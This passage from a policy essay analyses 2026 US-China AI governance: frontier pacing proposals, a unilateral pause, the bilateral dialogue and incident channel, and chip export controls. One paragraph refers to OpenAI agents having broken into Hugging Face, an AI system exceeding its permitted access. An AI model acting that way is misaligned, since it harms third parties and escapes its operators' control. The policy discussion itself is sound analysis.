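A law that slowed every company equally would also remove the need for a private agreement. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But American law can't slow Chinese developers. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had proposed a broader solution, an international authority similar to the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict their use. They also raised the possibility of a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability,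 backed by such an authority.

Karpf suspects that rules written by the leading companies would mostly protect their lead. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require. Anthropic would also stay in front if every company slowed down equally. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader more than a follower that was only catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei also wants to preserve states' freedom to pass stricter laws and injured people's freedom to sue. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

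President Trump's position has shifted repeatedly. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and two weeks later he signed the accord. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His condition about China would be much easier to meet if China accepted the same guardrails.

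### How much time a lead can buy

If China kept its present pace, the democracies could slow down only for as long as their lead lasted. That lead is about three to nine months by Raschka's and Ahmed's figures, less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. American companies' unreleased models add something to the lead. Slower progress in America would also slow Chinese developers that learn from American models, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

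Lifland thinks the third step can't wait, because he expects safe superintelligence to need many years of extra work, far more than any American lead could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He also expects that careful companies can make the risks very small. This is the main disagreement between them, and nobody has yet shown how long the safety work will take. A unilateral pause would be a more convincing signal than a 14-day wait because whoever paused would give up more, but even one month would use up a third of a three-month lead.

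A deal between the United States and China would still leave out most of the world. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks of this size need a body with wider legitimacy, and that the countries most exposed to cyber and biological attacks should help set testing standards.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI and prepare for crises, but they have agreed to almost no limits on what they build or use. Talks alone don't oblige either government to do anything, and crisis management only reduces the damage after something has gone wrong.

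After President Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
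| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" (SI) as a name for all AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). The difference is harmless while both terms mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble if officials had to decide whether an accident with an ordinary model counted as an "SI incident".

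Neither text defines an incident, which is the larger gap. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

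The channel could still prevent a disaster. If OpenAI's 700 agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. A quick call could have explained the accident and helped the bank stop it. But OpenAI would first have had to notice the break-in and tell Washington, and Beijing would have had to believe the explanation. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its country's AI was, or it might use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident.

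The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). Such arrangements can make rivals safer without slowing their race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal grew greatly in between.

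The next exchange on AI was due in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi planned to meet around a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This would only be talk, though it could be useful, because two governments that use the same tests would find it easier to agree on a limit later. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

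The two governments have come closest to restraint on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither side can check what the other's command systems do, but neither has much to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise is fairly easy to keep. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is broader and could apply to drones or cyberattacks, where a side that cheated might gain a real advantage from faster decisions. A binding rule for those uses would be more valuable but much harder to verify.

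Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that fairness between the two countries meant rejecting a zero-sum game and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Not seeking such an advantage through superintelligence would be the most important restraint. But Wang was talking about relations in general, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

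### Bargaining while the export controls continue

Less than a month after the summit, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected strongly (China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The older dispute over chips continues, although Washington allows some sales. To China, an American proposal that both countries slow down can look like an attempt to make the present gap permanent.

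Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. On this view, the controls make a slowdown possible because a larger lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety. The controls could also give China a reason to negotiate, if Washington were willing to relax them in return for limits that inspectors could check.

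The opposite view is that the controls make an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects them with the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins, and a government that expects its rival to act on that belief has good reason to race. Both effects are probably real. The controls help the second step of Amodei's plan but hinder the third unless Washington is willing to trade them away.

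Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe full restraint, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI. Both countries would have to give up the chance of winning the race, which is far more than either has offered.

Some of the steps towards such a deal could conflict. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. One, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, and inspectors could use it too. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress power over chip sales to China, so a president who wanted to trade chips for limits on training would have to persuade both Congress and Beijing.
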